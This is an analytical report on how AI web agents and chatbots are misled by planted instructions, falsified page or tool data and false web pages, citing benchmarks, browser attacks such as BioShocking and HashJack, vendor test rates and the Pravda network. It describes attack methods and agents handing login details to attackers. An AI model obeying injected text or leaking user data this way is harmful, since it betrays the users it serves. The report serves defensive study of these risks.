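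Adding these cases together would overstate the number of attackers. For example, the running-shoe site in Unit 42's report is also on Zscaler's list of sites connected to the fake software library.

As of early December 2026, none of these scans or investigations had identified a person or company that lost money or data because an agent obeyed a public web page. This is fairly weak evidence that no such losses have occurred. A web scan can detect an instruction, but it doesn't show what agents do after reading it. Someone whose assistant recommended the wrong product might never suspect the page, and a company that traced a loss to its own agent might not disclose it. To confirm a case, an investigator would need the agent's records showing that it read and followed the instruction, as well as evidence of the resulting loss.

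The attacks are possible. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in different ways within ten days in July 2026. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for indirect prompt injection. The largest count of hidden instructions comes from pages collected in October 2025, before most of the campaigns described here became known, so it may not reflect how many serious attempts agents encounter now.

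## The same hostile page tested on agents from several companies

Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and smaller companies may all read the same popular page. Scans of the web can show that a hidden instruction exists, but not whether it would mislead more than one company's agents. To find out, researchers have given several agents the same or equivalent content. Some researchers keep the agent's software fixed and change only the language model inside it. Others test finished browsers and extensions, which also differ in how they read a page and what safeguards they have.

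### Six models on copies of real websites

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested agents on copies of six well-known sites, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn. They wrote 18 everyday tasks, such as looking up an event in a calendar, and paired each with 35 planted messages, for 630 trials per model. They placed the messages where an ordinary user of the site can write, and designed them to persuade the agent to click a button or link. An attack succeeded if the click took the agent to an outside site.

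| Model | Ordinary tasks completed, with no attack | Clicked the planted element |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

Overall, the agents clicked in 948 of 3,780 trials, or 25%. Llama's 17% rate probably doesn't show strong resistance, because Llama completed so few ordinary tasks that it may often have made a mistake before it could click anything.

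The models often failed on the same pages. Of the 80 trials in which GPT-5 clicked, Claude Sonnet 3.7 also clicked in 72. If their failures had been independent, they would have both clicked in about 16. The correlation r between their failures, as defined earlier, is about 0.66.

The published overlaps also show that between 10 and 59 pages misled all six models. Of the 80 pages that misled GPT-5, the other five models resisted 8, 9, 15, 17 and 21. If no two models resisted the same page, those add up to 70, which leaves 10 pages that misled every model. The maximum is 59 because one model resisted 21 of the 80. A single page can therefore mislead models from five companies, though only a small share of the 630 pages did.

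Some of the planted messages were more effective than others, which helps to explain the overlap. In a controlled comparison of two common kinds of clickable element, Claude Sonnet 3.7 clicked one kind in 46% of trials and the other in 6%, and two other models showed similar gaps.

Korgul and colleagues also found that attacks that worked on GPT-5 worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, while attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1 did so only 39.1% of the time. They conclude that an attacker could develop a message against the strongest model and expect it to work on weaker ones. But part of the difference arises because DeepSeek-R1 failed more often, 273 times in all. The 71 pages on which both models failed therefore make up 89% of GPT-5's failures but only 26% of DeepSeek-R1's.

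All six models date from 2025 and ran inside the same agent software, so the figures compare the models rather than the products people use. Korgul and colleagues measured clicks rather than completed thefts because the attacker controls everything the agent reads after it arrives at the new site.

The choice of measure matters even more in the web agent benchmark WASP. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites WASP's attack success rates as 16% to 86%, but the top figure counts partial diversion. When an agent starts on the attacker's task and doesn't finish, it can be hard to tell whether it refused or lacked the skill to finish. If agents fail mainly because they lack skill, more capable agents could complete more attacks unless they also get better at resisting them.

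### What the largest public competition found

The most extensive evidence on transfer comes from a competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, with government AI institutes in Britain and the United States and several leading developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from nine companies and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%).

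The competition had 41 scenarios, each with a harmless task for the agent and a place where the attacker could put text. In most of them, the attacker had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final answer to the user. A user would have little reason to suspect such an attack, which may be one reason confirmed victims are so hard to find.

Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Only eight scenarios involved an agent that used a screen, mouse and keyboard, the closest match to a browser agent. In those, attacks succeeded 1.1% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 16.2% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

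To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again on all the models that could handle the scenario. Opus 4.5 fell to 2.5% of them, while Alibaba's Qwen3 VL fell to 53%. The result depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten:

- The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model.
- Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 succeeded more than 10% of the time on most other models, but only 1% to 5% of the time on Opus 4.5.
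- Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks able to overcome strong safety training exploit a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions. That is plausible, but another explanation is possible. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 13 of the 37 main scenarios, so most of the successful attacks on it must come from those 13, which may have been the easiest to attack on every model. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model to another, which would make transfer look more common.

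Some attacks needed hardly any adaptation to work on a new model or task. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical texts that between them worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. This is stronger evidence that the models share a weakness than a general similarity in attack methods would be.

### Tests of browsers and extensions

A finished product can be safer or less safe than the model inside it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied planted text that imitates data the agent trusts, such as its own software's list of the buttons on a page, rather than giving the agent orders. The agent keeps working on the user's task but acts on false information. For example, it might buy a product while trying to open more reviews.

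The researchers demonstrated the attack in July 2026 on three real web agents: Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity (a coding tool that can also browse) and Nanobrowser. The attack failed on OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, which gives the elements of each page random labels that an outsider can't predict.

Separate tests of six models show how much difference the surrounding software makes. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini accepted falsified page data in every case, compared with 33% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's models were the most easily fooled, yet its browser was the only one that resisted. Random labels that the attacker couldn't guess reduced the acceptance rate to zero for all six models.

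Choi and colleagues also compared falsified data with ordinary planted instructions in a simulated office and banking environment. An agent running on GPT-5.2 followed 0.2% of 935 planted instructions but was misled by 49% of 108 falsified-data attacks. A company could therefore report a very low success rate for planted instructions while its agent remained highly vulnerable to falsified data.

Claude in Chrome asked the user for permission before it clicked, but its message didn't identify the button, so the user couldn't tell whether it was the right one. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the researchers' reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper appeared.

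#### One technique on six products

On 29 June 2026, the security company LayerX published an attack called BioShocking, which comes closer to showing that one page can work on many companies' products. The page convinces an agent that it is playing a game, so the agent follows the game's rules instead of its normal safety rules. LayerX tried this on ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Anthropic's Chrome extension. All six copied login details and sent them to the attacker, according to TweakTown's *Security researchers trick AI browsers into revealing passwords using BioShock-inspired prompt injection*.

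The login details were in a plain text file that LayerX had set up for the test. The demonstration shows that each product could be fooled, but not how often. LayerX sells protection for AI browsers, so it has an interest in publicising their weaknesses. Still, the attack worked on all six products, each from a different company, which is hard to explain as a flaw in one company's model.

LayerX had reported the problem to the companies between October 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI fixed it, Anthropic's patch failed and Perplexity ignored the report, according to SecurityWeek, while the other three companies never replied. Each fix protected only that company's users, so a page that no longer worked on Atlas could still have worked on other companies' agents.

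#### Different attacks, different results

Other tests produced a different list of vulnerable products. HashJack, which the research team Cato CTRL described in late 2025, hides instructions in a web address instead of in the page. It affected Comet, Microsoft's Copilot in Edge and Gemini in Chrome, but not Claude for Chrome or Atlas, according to Particle.news' *‘HashJack’ Exposes AI Browser Weakness as Microsoft and Perplexity Patch, Google Declines*. Microsoft and Perplexity fixed the problem within weeks of each other. Google rated it low severity and declined to change what it called intended behaviour.

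In August 2026, the security company Zenity presented weaknesses in all five of these products, which it calls PleaseFix, at the Black Hat conference, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*. Zenity used different techniques against Atlas and Claude in Chrome, so although both were vulnerable, its results don't show that the same page would have worked on both. Zenity had told OpenAI and Anthropic about the problems in late 2025 and early 2026, but they were still unpatched in August, according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*.

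| Attack | ChatGPT Atlas | Claude in Chrome | Perplexity Comet | Gemini in Chrome | Microsoft Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HashJack | Resisted | Resisted | Affected | Affected | Affected |
| BioShocking | Affected | Affected | Affected | – | – |
| Falsified page data | Resisted | Affected | – | – | – |
| PleaseFix | Affected | Affected | Affected | Affected | Affected |

Every product in the table fell to at least one attack. The table probably makes browsers look worse than they are, because security companies tend to publish attacks that work. It still shows that resistance to one attack is a poor guide to resistance to another. Atlas and Claude in Chrome, for instance, both withstood HashJack but fell to BioShocking.

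Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's information, but an agent with access to both can carry information between them. A University of Washington team found conditions that could allow this in four of the seven agentic browsers it studied: Atlas, Comet, Claude for Chrome and Chrome with Gemini. It demonstrated a working attack only on Atlas.

Some of these results are for OpenAI's Atlas, which is now discontinued. Zahn (2026) noted in *Claude, Gemini, Comet* that OpenAI had scheduled it to close on 9 August 2026.

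### The rates that companies publish

Developers usually report their own injection tests in a *system card*, a document that describes a new model's abilities and safety. Anthropic gives the most detailed figures, and they have improved quickly. In 2025, a single strong attack from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. The model's rate in the public competition was only 0.5% because that average also includes the weak attempts.

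Anthropic's May 2026 card for Opus 4.8 reported that attacks on its browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without the product's additional safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them, according to VentureBeat. Two months later, no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, The Decoder reported in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---:|
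| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's browser test, without safeguards | 31.5% succeeded |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's browser test, with safeguards | 0.5% succeeded |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test, up to 15 attempts | 5.5% succeeded |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test | 0% succeeded |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% succeeded |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's internal test of connectors | Score of 0.963 |

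Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios doesn't prove that Opus 5 is immune. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent encounters, the true share of vulnerable situations could be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. Some attacks do work on the same model outside the browser, where it had a 2.0% attack success rate in Gray Swan's test. That figure allows up to 15 attempts, so the average success rate for a single attempt must be between 0.13% and 2.0%.

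OpenAI's April 2026 figure for GPT-5.5 covers connectors, which link a model to outside services such as email. If the figure is the share of attacks the model resisted, about 3.7% succeeded. This rate can't be compared directly with Anthropic's browser results because each company chose its own attacks and definition of success.

Outside tests give a clearer comparison for Google. In Gray Swan's reruns, 16% of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three companies have since released newer models. Anthropic, for example, published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, so even the Opus 5 figures no longer describe its latest model.

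Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times, with rounds as late as August 2026. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it has also run a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents in the software that companies deploy. That contest should give a better estimate of the risk to users than the first competition, whose organisers asked companies to switch off their filters.

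### What a low rate means on a busy page

A success rate that looks negligible for one agent can still produce many victims if enough agents read the page. Suppose agents visit a page 100,000 times and its planted instruction works on 0.5% of visits:

**Expected successes = 100,000 × 0.005 = 500**

At 1%, there would be 1,000. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described Anthropic's earlier 1% rate as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem".

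This calculation assumes that 0.5% is the success rate for the text on the page, but the competition's 0.5% for Opus 4.5 is an average over thousands of different texts, most of which failed. The average would also be 0.5% if 99% of texts never worked and 1% worked on half of all visits. In that case, an attacker who published one of the texts at random would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of about 50,000 successes and would otherwise get none. By testing the texts first and publishing one that worked, the attacker could expect about 50,000 successes every time.

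Real attacks don't divide so neatly, but the evidence suggests a similar pattern. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally beaten, at least half worked again. The 2025 results for Opus 4.5 also suggest that some attacks or situations are much more dangerous than others. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time instead of 63%.

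A mix of agents from different companies may offer little protection against a carefully chosen text. If the competition's transfer rates held on the open web, a text that had worked on Opus 4.5 would also work on many other models in roughly half or more of their visits. A text that had worked only on Qwen3 VL would probably not harm Opus 4.5's users, but it could still affect users of weaker models.

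Rates are probably lower in practice. Competitors could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, whereas the owner of a public page doesn't know what each visiting agent's user has asked for. Companies also run filters around their models, and Anthropic's results for Opus 4.8 suggest that such safeguards can stop most attacks that the model alone would not.

The harm also depends on what each agent can access. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) reported success rates of 80% to 100% for attacks on web agents and described nine kinds of harm, some possible only on certain types of agent. An agent that runs as an extension in the user's own browser can use accounts that are already logged in and, if the user has allowed it on a site, turn on the camera. An agent in an isolated remote browser usually can't access the user's files or saved passwords.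 The same page could therefore fool both agents but steal data from only one.

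## False information that many systems read at once

Unlike a hidden command, false information can cause harm even when an agent does its user's task correctly, because the agent starts from a false premise. If someone forges a news report of an explosion, a trading program that sells shares and a chatbot that summarises the report are both working as their makers intended. The report contains no commands, so a filter that looks for them won't catch it. Fake traffic reports mislead navigation apps in the same way.

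### The false Associated Press tweet of 2013

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. According to Brown in *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)*, the tweet went out at 1:07 pm and heavy selling began about two minutes later. Futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell about 16 points in two to three minutes. AP issued a correction at 1:12 pm. The futures were back at their earlier level within six minutes of the tweet.

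The Dow Jones index fell by 145 points (about 1%), according to The Trade's *Don’t make a hash of it!*, or by more than 150 points, according to Associated Press (2013). Oil prices and the yield on US government bonds also dipped briefly.

Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks* reported that investors sold $134 billion of stock. That figure is probably the fall in the market's total value, which The Week put at $136 billion. A 0.9% fall in the S&P 500 would cause a loss of about that size even if very few shares were traded, because a lower price reduces the value of every share.

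Many commentators blamed computers. Some trading firms ran programs that scanned news sources, including Twitter, for particular words and traded on what they found. Joe Saluzzi, a stock trader and critic of high-speed trading, told Dawn that people alone would not have reacted this way. Gandel (2013) pointed out in *Tweet Retreat* that less than a year earlier, the futurist Jamais Cascio had predicted almost exactly this kind of crash, in which hackers would plant a fake story and Twitter bots would spread it.

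The two-minute delay is some evidence against this explanation. A program that trades on keywords needs less than a second to react, but two minutes is long enough for people to read a tweet and sell. However, programs that react to prices could have joined in once the market began to fall, so people may have started the selling and computers may have accelerated it. Rappler, summarising a Bloomberg report, credits the recovery to human traders who checked the facts. Settling the question would require trading records that show who sold first and why.

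This case is closer to the interdependence cascade that Franklin and colleagues describe than the 2010 flash crash was, because it began with a deliberate false signal. The post came from AP's real account, so an accurate label of its origin would not have exposed it as false. The damage was brief because AP could deny the story within minutes. Many false claims on the web have no such authority to correct them.

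### One invented web page

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested how little false material it takes to change the answers of chatbots that search the web. He spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website that ranked him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, based on a championship that never took place.

Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) were repeating the false claim from this one page, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. AI Overviews still gave the false answer several days later, according to The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026).

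In *The AI Slop Loop*, Ray describes a similar result from publishing an article about a Google search update in January 2026 that never happened, with an invented detail about pizza. Google's AI Overviews presented the update as real and linked the pizza detail to Google's actual trouble with pizza questions in 2024. ChatGPT also repeated the story, but warned that it didn't match Google's official announcements. Ray notes that ChatGPT is believed to use Google's search results. If so, a page that ranks well in Google's index can reach ChatGPT's users as well as Google's.

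Assistants don't all rely on the same sources, though. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) compared four assistants on 100 claims about topics prone to misinformation. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited non-credible ones more often on sensitive topics.

Germain and Ray both wrote about events that nobody else had covered, so their articles had little competition. The search-marketing company Ahrefs tested false stories that did have competition. It invented a luxury paperweight company, gave it a website with an official FAQ, and published conflicting stories elsewhere. Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode all relied more on a fake investigation on the blogging site Medium than on the official answers, according to Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*.

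Mateusz Makosiewicz, who ran the test, concluded that "the most detailed story wins, even if it's false", as quoted in PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search*. This conclusion is a little too strong because the company didn't exist, so its official website was as fictional as the Medium article and had no reputation to give it more weight. A well-known company's website might do better.

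In an early 2024 experiment, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two research papers. By April, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were all describing it as real, sometimes to users who had asked only about symptoms (Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*). Some scientists also cited the papers, even though at least one of the papers stated that it was entirely made up.

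### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English sites had only about 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, suspects that the articles are meant for machines to read, and calls the tactic "LLM grooming".

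For *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in a third of their answers, and 56 of the 450 answers linked to false Pravda stories.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate a few weeks later. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim.

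| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Wording of questions | Neutral, leading and malicious | Neutral, asking for yes or no |
| What counted as a false answer | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | Confirming the claim |
| False answers | 33.6% | 5% |
| Answers that cited Pravda | 12% | 8% |

The wording of the prompts probably explains much of the difference. A third of NewsGuard's prompts assumed the claim was true, and another third came from an imagined user who wanted to produce propaganda, sometimes with instructions for bypassing the chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard didn't publish separate results for each style. Its percentages imply that 151 answers were false and 150 were responses to malicious prompts, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how often a merely curious person would be misled. Even when asked neutrally, four of the ten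 chatbots confirmed a false story that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Donald Trump.

NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malicious prompts on the grounds that real users have agendas too. That is a good reason to test such prompts, but not to combine their results with those from neutral questions in one figure.

NewsGuard also argues that later replications give different results because fact-checks have appeared in the meantime. Those fact-checks may have helped the chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues tested, since five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's published report. NewsGuard adds that it tests claims in the month they are spreading, but that doesn't fit this audit well, because its sample came from claims spread over almost three years.

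#### Manipulation or missing coverage

Alyukov and colleagues blame *data voids*, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. All 34 answers that cited Pravda were to questions about narrow claims, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, and none were to the three questions about broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked. Most of the 34 rejected the claim or called it unverified.

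This is good evidence about why chatbots cite Pravda, but it explains few of the false answers. Pravda links supported only four of the 21. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never cited Pravda. Its errors may have come from other websites, its training data or the model making something up, a possibility that Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out.

Data voids and manipulation can also combine. Germain created a void by inventing a championship, then filled it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could do this, but doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. The network's intentions make no difference to a user who receives a false answer, but they matter more when choosing a remedy. Blocking Pravda's sites would achieve little if the network keeps opening new ones, as NewsGuard reports.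 Reliable coverage of a neglected topic would help against any source of false claims.

Later audits suggest that web access has both benefits and drawbacks. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of responses in which chatbots in NewsGuard's tests declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, while the share containing false claims rose from 18% to 35%, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. If all the other responses were correct, the share of correct answers also rose, from 51% to 65%.

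The most recent test is more encouraging. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard put 30 neutral or leading questions to six chatbots in July 2026, based on recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. Search engines failed to challenge the claims more often than the chatbots did. A search engine failed if every relevant link on the first page repeated the claim. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the claims, while Google's debunked most of them. Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use.

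All six chatbots rejected a false claim about a widely reported event, namely that Ukraine had shelled one of its own historic monasteries. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, whom NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This finding supports the data-void explanation.

#### How many people a void can affect

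A false page in a data void usually misleads few people, because topics that few people write about are often topics that few people ask about. Suppose 100,000 people ask a chatbot about a famous event and 1% get a false answer, while 200 people ask about an obscure event and half get a false answer. The false answers mislead 1,000 people about the famous event and only 100 about the obscure one.

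Breaking news is an exception, because for a few minutes after the AP tweet, there was almost no other coverage and everyone wanted to know what had happened. An attacker may also need to mislead only a few people. In August 2026, US prosecutors charged an Oregon man with posing as a San Francisco 49ers football player and, with an accomplice, defrauding at least 26 women of about $1.3 million. Some of the women grew suspicious and looked him up. Because of his false social media posts, search engines and AI "occasionally stated" that he was a real player, according to court documents quoted in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026).

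These are allegations, and the documents don't show how much of the money the women would have kept if the AI answers had been right. Still, this case is closer to a real loss than anything found by scanning the web for hidden instructions. The man only had to post about himself under a name that hardly anyone else had written about.

AI systems can also repeat false information when nobody intended to deceive. Elliott (2026), in *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, describes how Google's AI answers, which had drawn on a real company's fictional website, briefly made him believe he had missed something major in his reporting.

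### Falsified tool results

Agents also get information from tools such as databases and paper archives, and many agents may use the same tool. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, tested what happens when a tool returns false results. They placed software between each agent and its tools to replace some genuine results with fakes, and ran more than 11,000 trials on five agents built on models from 2024.

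In one set of trials, an agent searched for evidence on a claim, received ten passages and judged whether the claim was true. Excluding cases in which it declined to give a verdict, the agent was wrong 7.9% of the time when all ten passages were genuine, 40.2% when one was false, and 57.9% when five were. An attacker can therefore mislead an agent without controlling most of what it reads. Plain, neutral wording misled the agents more than a formal or gossipy style did, so a filter for sensational language would miss some of the most effective fakes.

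The other trials tested navigation. The agent reviewed research on a topic by following references from paper to paper, with a limit of ten tool calls. Zhan and colleagues added fake papers that cited one another in loops. An agent could waste many of its calls on these papers without believing anything false. The researchers later repeated both tests on five newer agents.

| Agent | Wrong verdicts, with half the passages false | Followed the fake papers |
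|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3 70B | 55.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (newer) | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 (newer) | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5 (newer) | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 (newer) | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (newer) | 52.4% | 71.4% |

Llama's 5.6% doesn't show resistance, because it looked up a paper and followed its references in only eight of 450 runs and entered the trap in seven of those. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result also looks better because it used its tools less. When it did follow references, it entered the trap about half the time, which may explain why the newer Claude appears to do worse.

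Zhan and colleagues conclude that resistance to false content does not predict resistance to misleading navigation. For their main statistical evidence, they trained a model to predict the success of one kind of attack and then applied it to the other. It scored 0.55 in one direction and 0.58 in the other, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. This suggests that the two attacks succeed for different reasons. The success of false content depends on how the agent judges what it reads, while the success of misleading navigation depends on how readily the agent follows references.

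Some agents did relatively well or badly on both tests. Among the newer agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 had the two lowest rates on both, and among the older ones, Qwen2.5 had the highest on both. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other. It is safer to conclude that an agent that does well on false content may still do badly on navigation, since even the two best newer agents entered the trap in more than half their runs.

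The researchers also tried two simple defences. One filtered out text that a language model found improbable, and the other told the agents to scrutinise what their tools returned. Either defence stopped the navigation trap, but false content still succeeded in 14% to 22% of cases, compared with 41% without a defence. The defences also made the agents too suspicious of genuine results. When there was no attack, the agents completed 83% of their tasks without the defences and only 48% to 58% with them.

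## Whether different models fail together

When Thomas Germain's invented championship appeared on the web, ChatGPT and Gemini repeated it, but Claude did not. A false page, planted instruction or altered sign can mislead a mixed population only if its models share the relevant weakness. Attack experiments on cars and web agents have tested this directly, with mixed results. A larger body of related research measures how often different models make the same mistakes on ordinary, unaltered inputs.

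### From a shared algorithm to shared errors

Computer security researchers often compare identical software to a crop of a single variety, which one disease can wipe out. On this view, sharing one algorithm works better than using several under normal conditions, but much worse after an unexpected shock. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing one algorithm is not always better, even without a shock.

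In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. If the errors in the rankings meet two conditions, there is always some algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt even though both would hire better people if neither used it.

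For example, suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60% of the time. (The calculation uses the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely.) The table shows the average value of the candidate a firm hires.

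| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each gets 6.18 on average instead of 6.21. The firm that chooses second bears the loss, because it has to take the next name on a list the first firm has used. An independent ranking would give it a new chance to spot a good candidate whom the first ranking underrated.

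The loss in this example is tiny. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to gravely threaten overall welfare there. The theorem also depends on competition for a limited supply of candidates, whereas any number of agents can read the same web page. And because it assumes that both firms use the same algorithm, it can't show whether different companies' models are alike.

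*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined whether different commercial systems fail together. It used data from an audit of such systems between 2020 and 2022, which covered three tasks: recognising emotions in faces, recognising spoken commands, and judging whether a text is positive or negative. The audit included three competing systems for each task, from suppliers such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and eleven datasets in all.

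The researchers counted the cases that all three systems got wrong, which they call systemic failures. If the systems failed independently, the share of such cases would be the product of the three error rates. The table compares this product with the observed share for five of the datasets.

| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
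|---|---|---:|---:|
| Faces (AFNET) | 27.7%, 31.7%, 35.9% | 3.2% | 17.8% |
| Speech (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Speech (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% |
| Text (IMDB) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Text (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

All eleven datasets had more systemic failures than independence predicts, from about three times as many on IMDB to more than 200 times as many on FLUENT. The largest ratios are for the most accurate systems, and they exaggerate the effect because the product of three small error rates is tiny. The best system's error rate is a more useful baseline, and Toups and colleagues found that the rate of systemic failure was often about half of it. In those datasets, when the best system failed, the other two also failed about half the time.

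Improvements to individual systems did little to reduce these shared failures. When a system improved from one year to the next, only 10% of the errors it fixed were ones that both competitors had also made, although such errors made up 27% of those it could have fixed. For example, Amazon's system for judging text fixed 303 errors on WAIMAI in a year, but in each case at least one competitor had already been right.

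### The same wrong answer

The systems in that audit predate ChatGPT. For language models, the broadest evidence comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, who used three sets of responses:

- 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models;
- 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University;
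- 20 models rating how well a CV fitted a job, for 1,800 pairs of CVs and jobs.

The researchers measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On HELM, the average pair agreed 60% of the time, while two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than random choice would predict.

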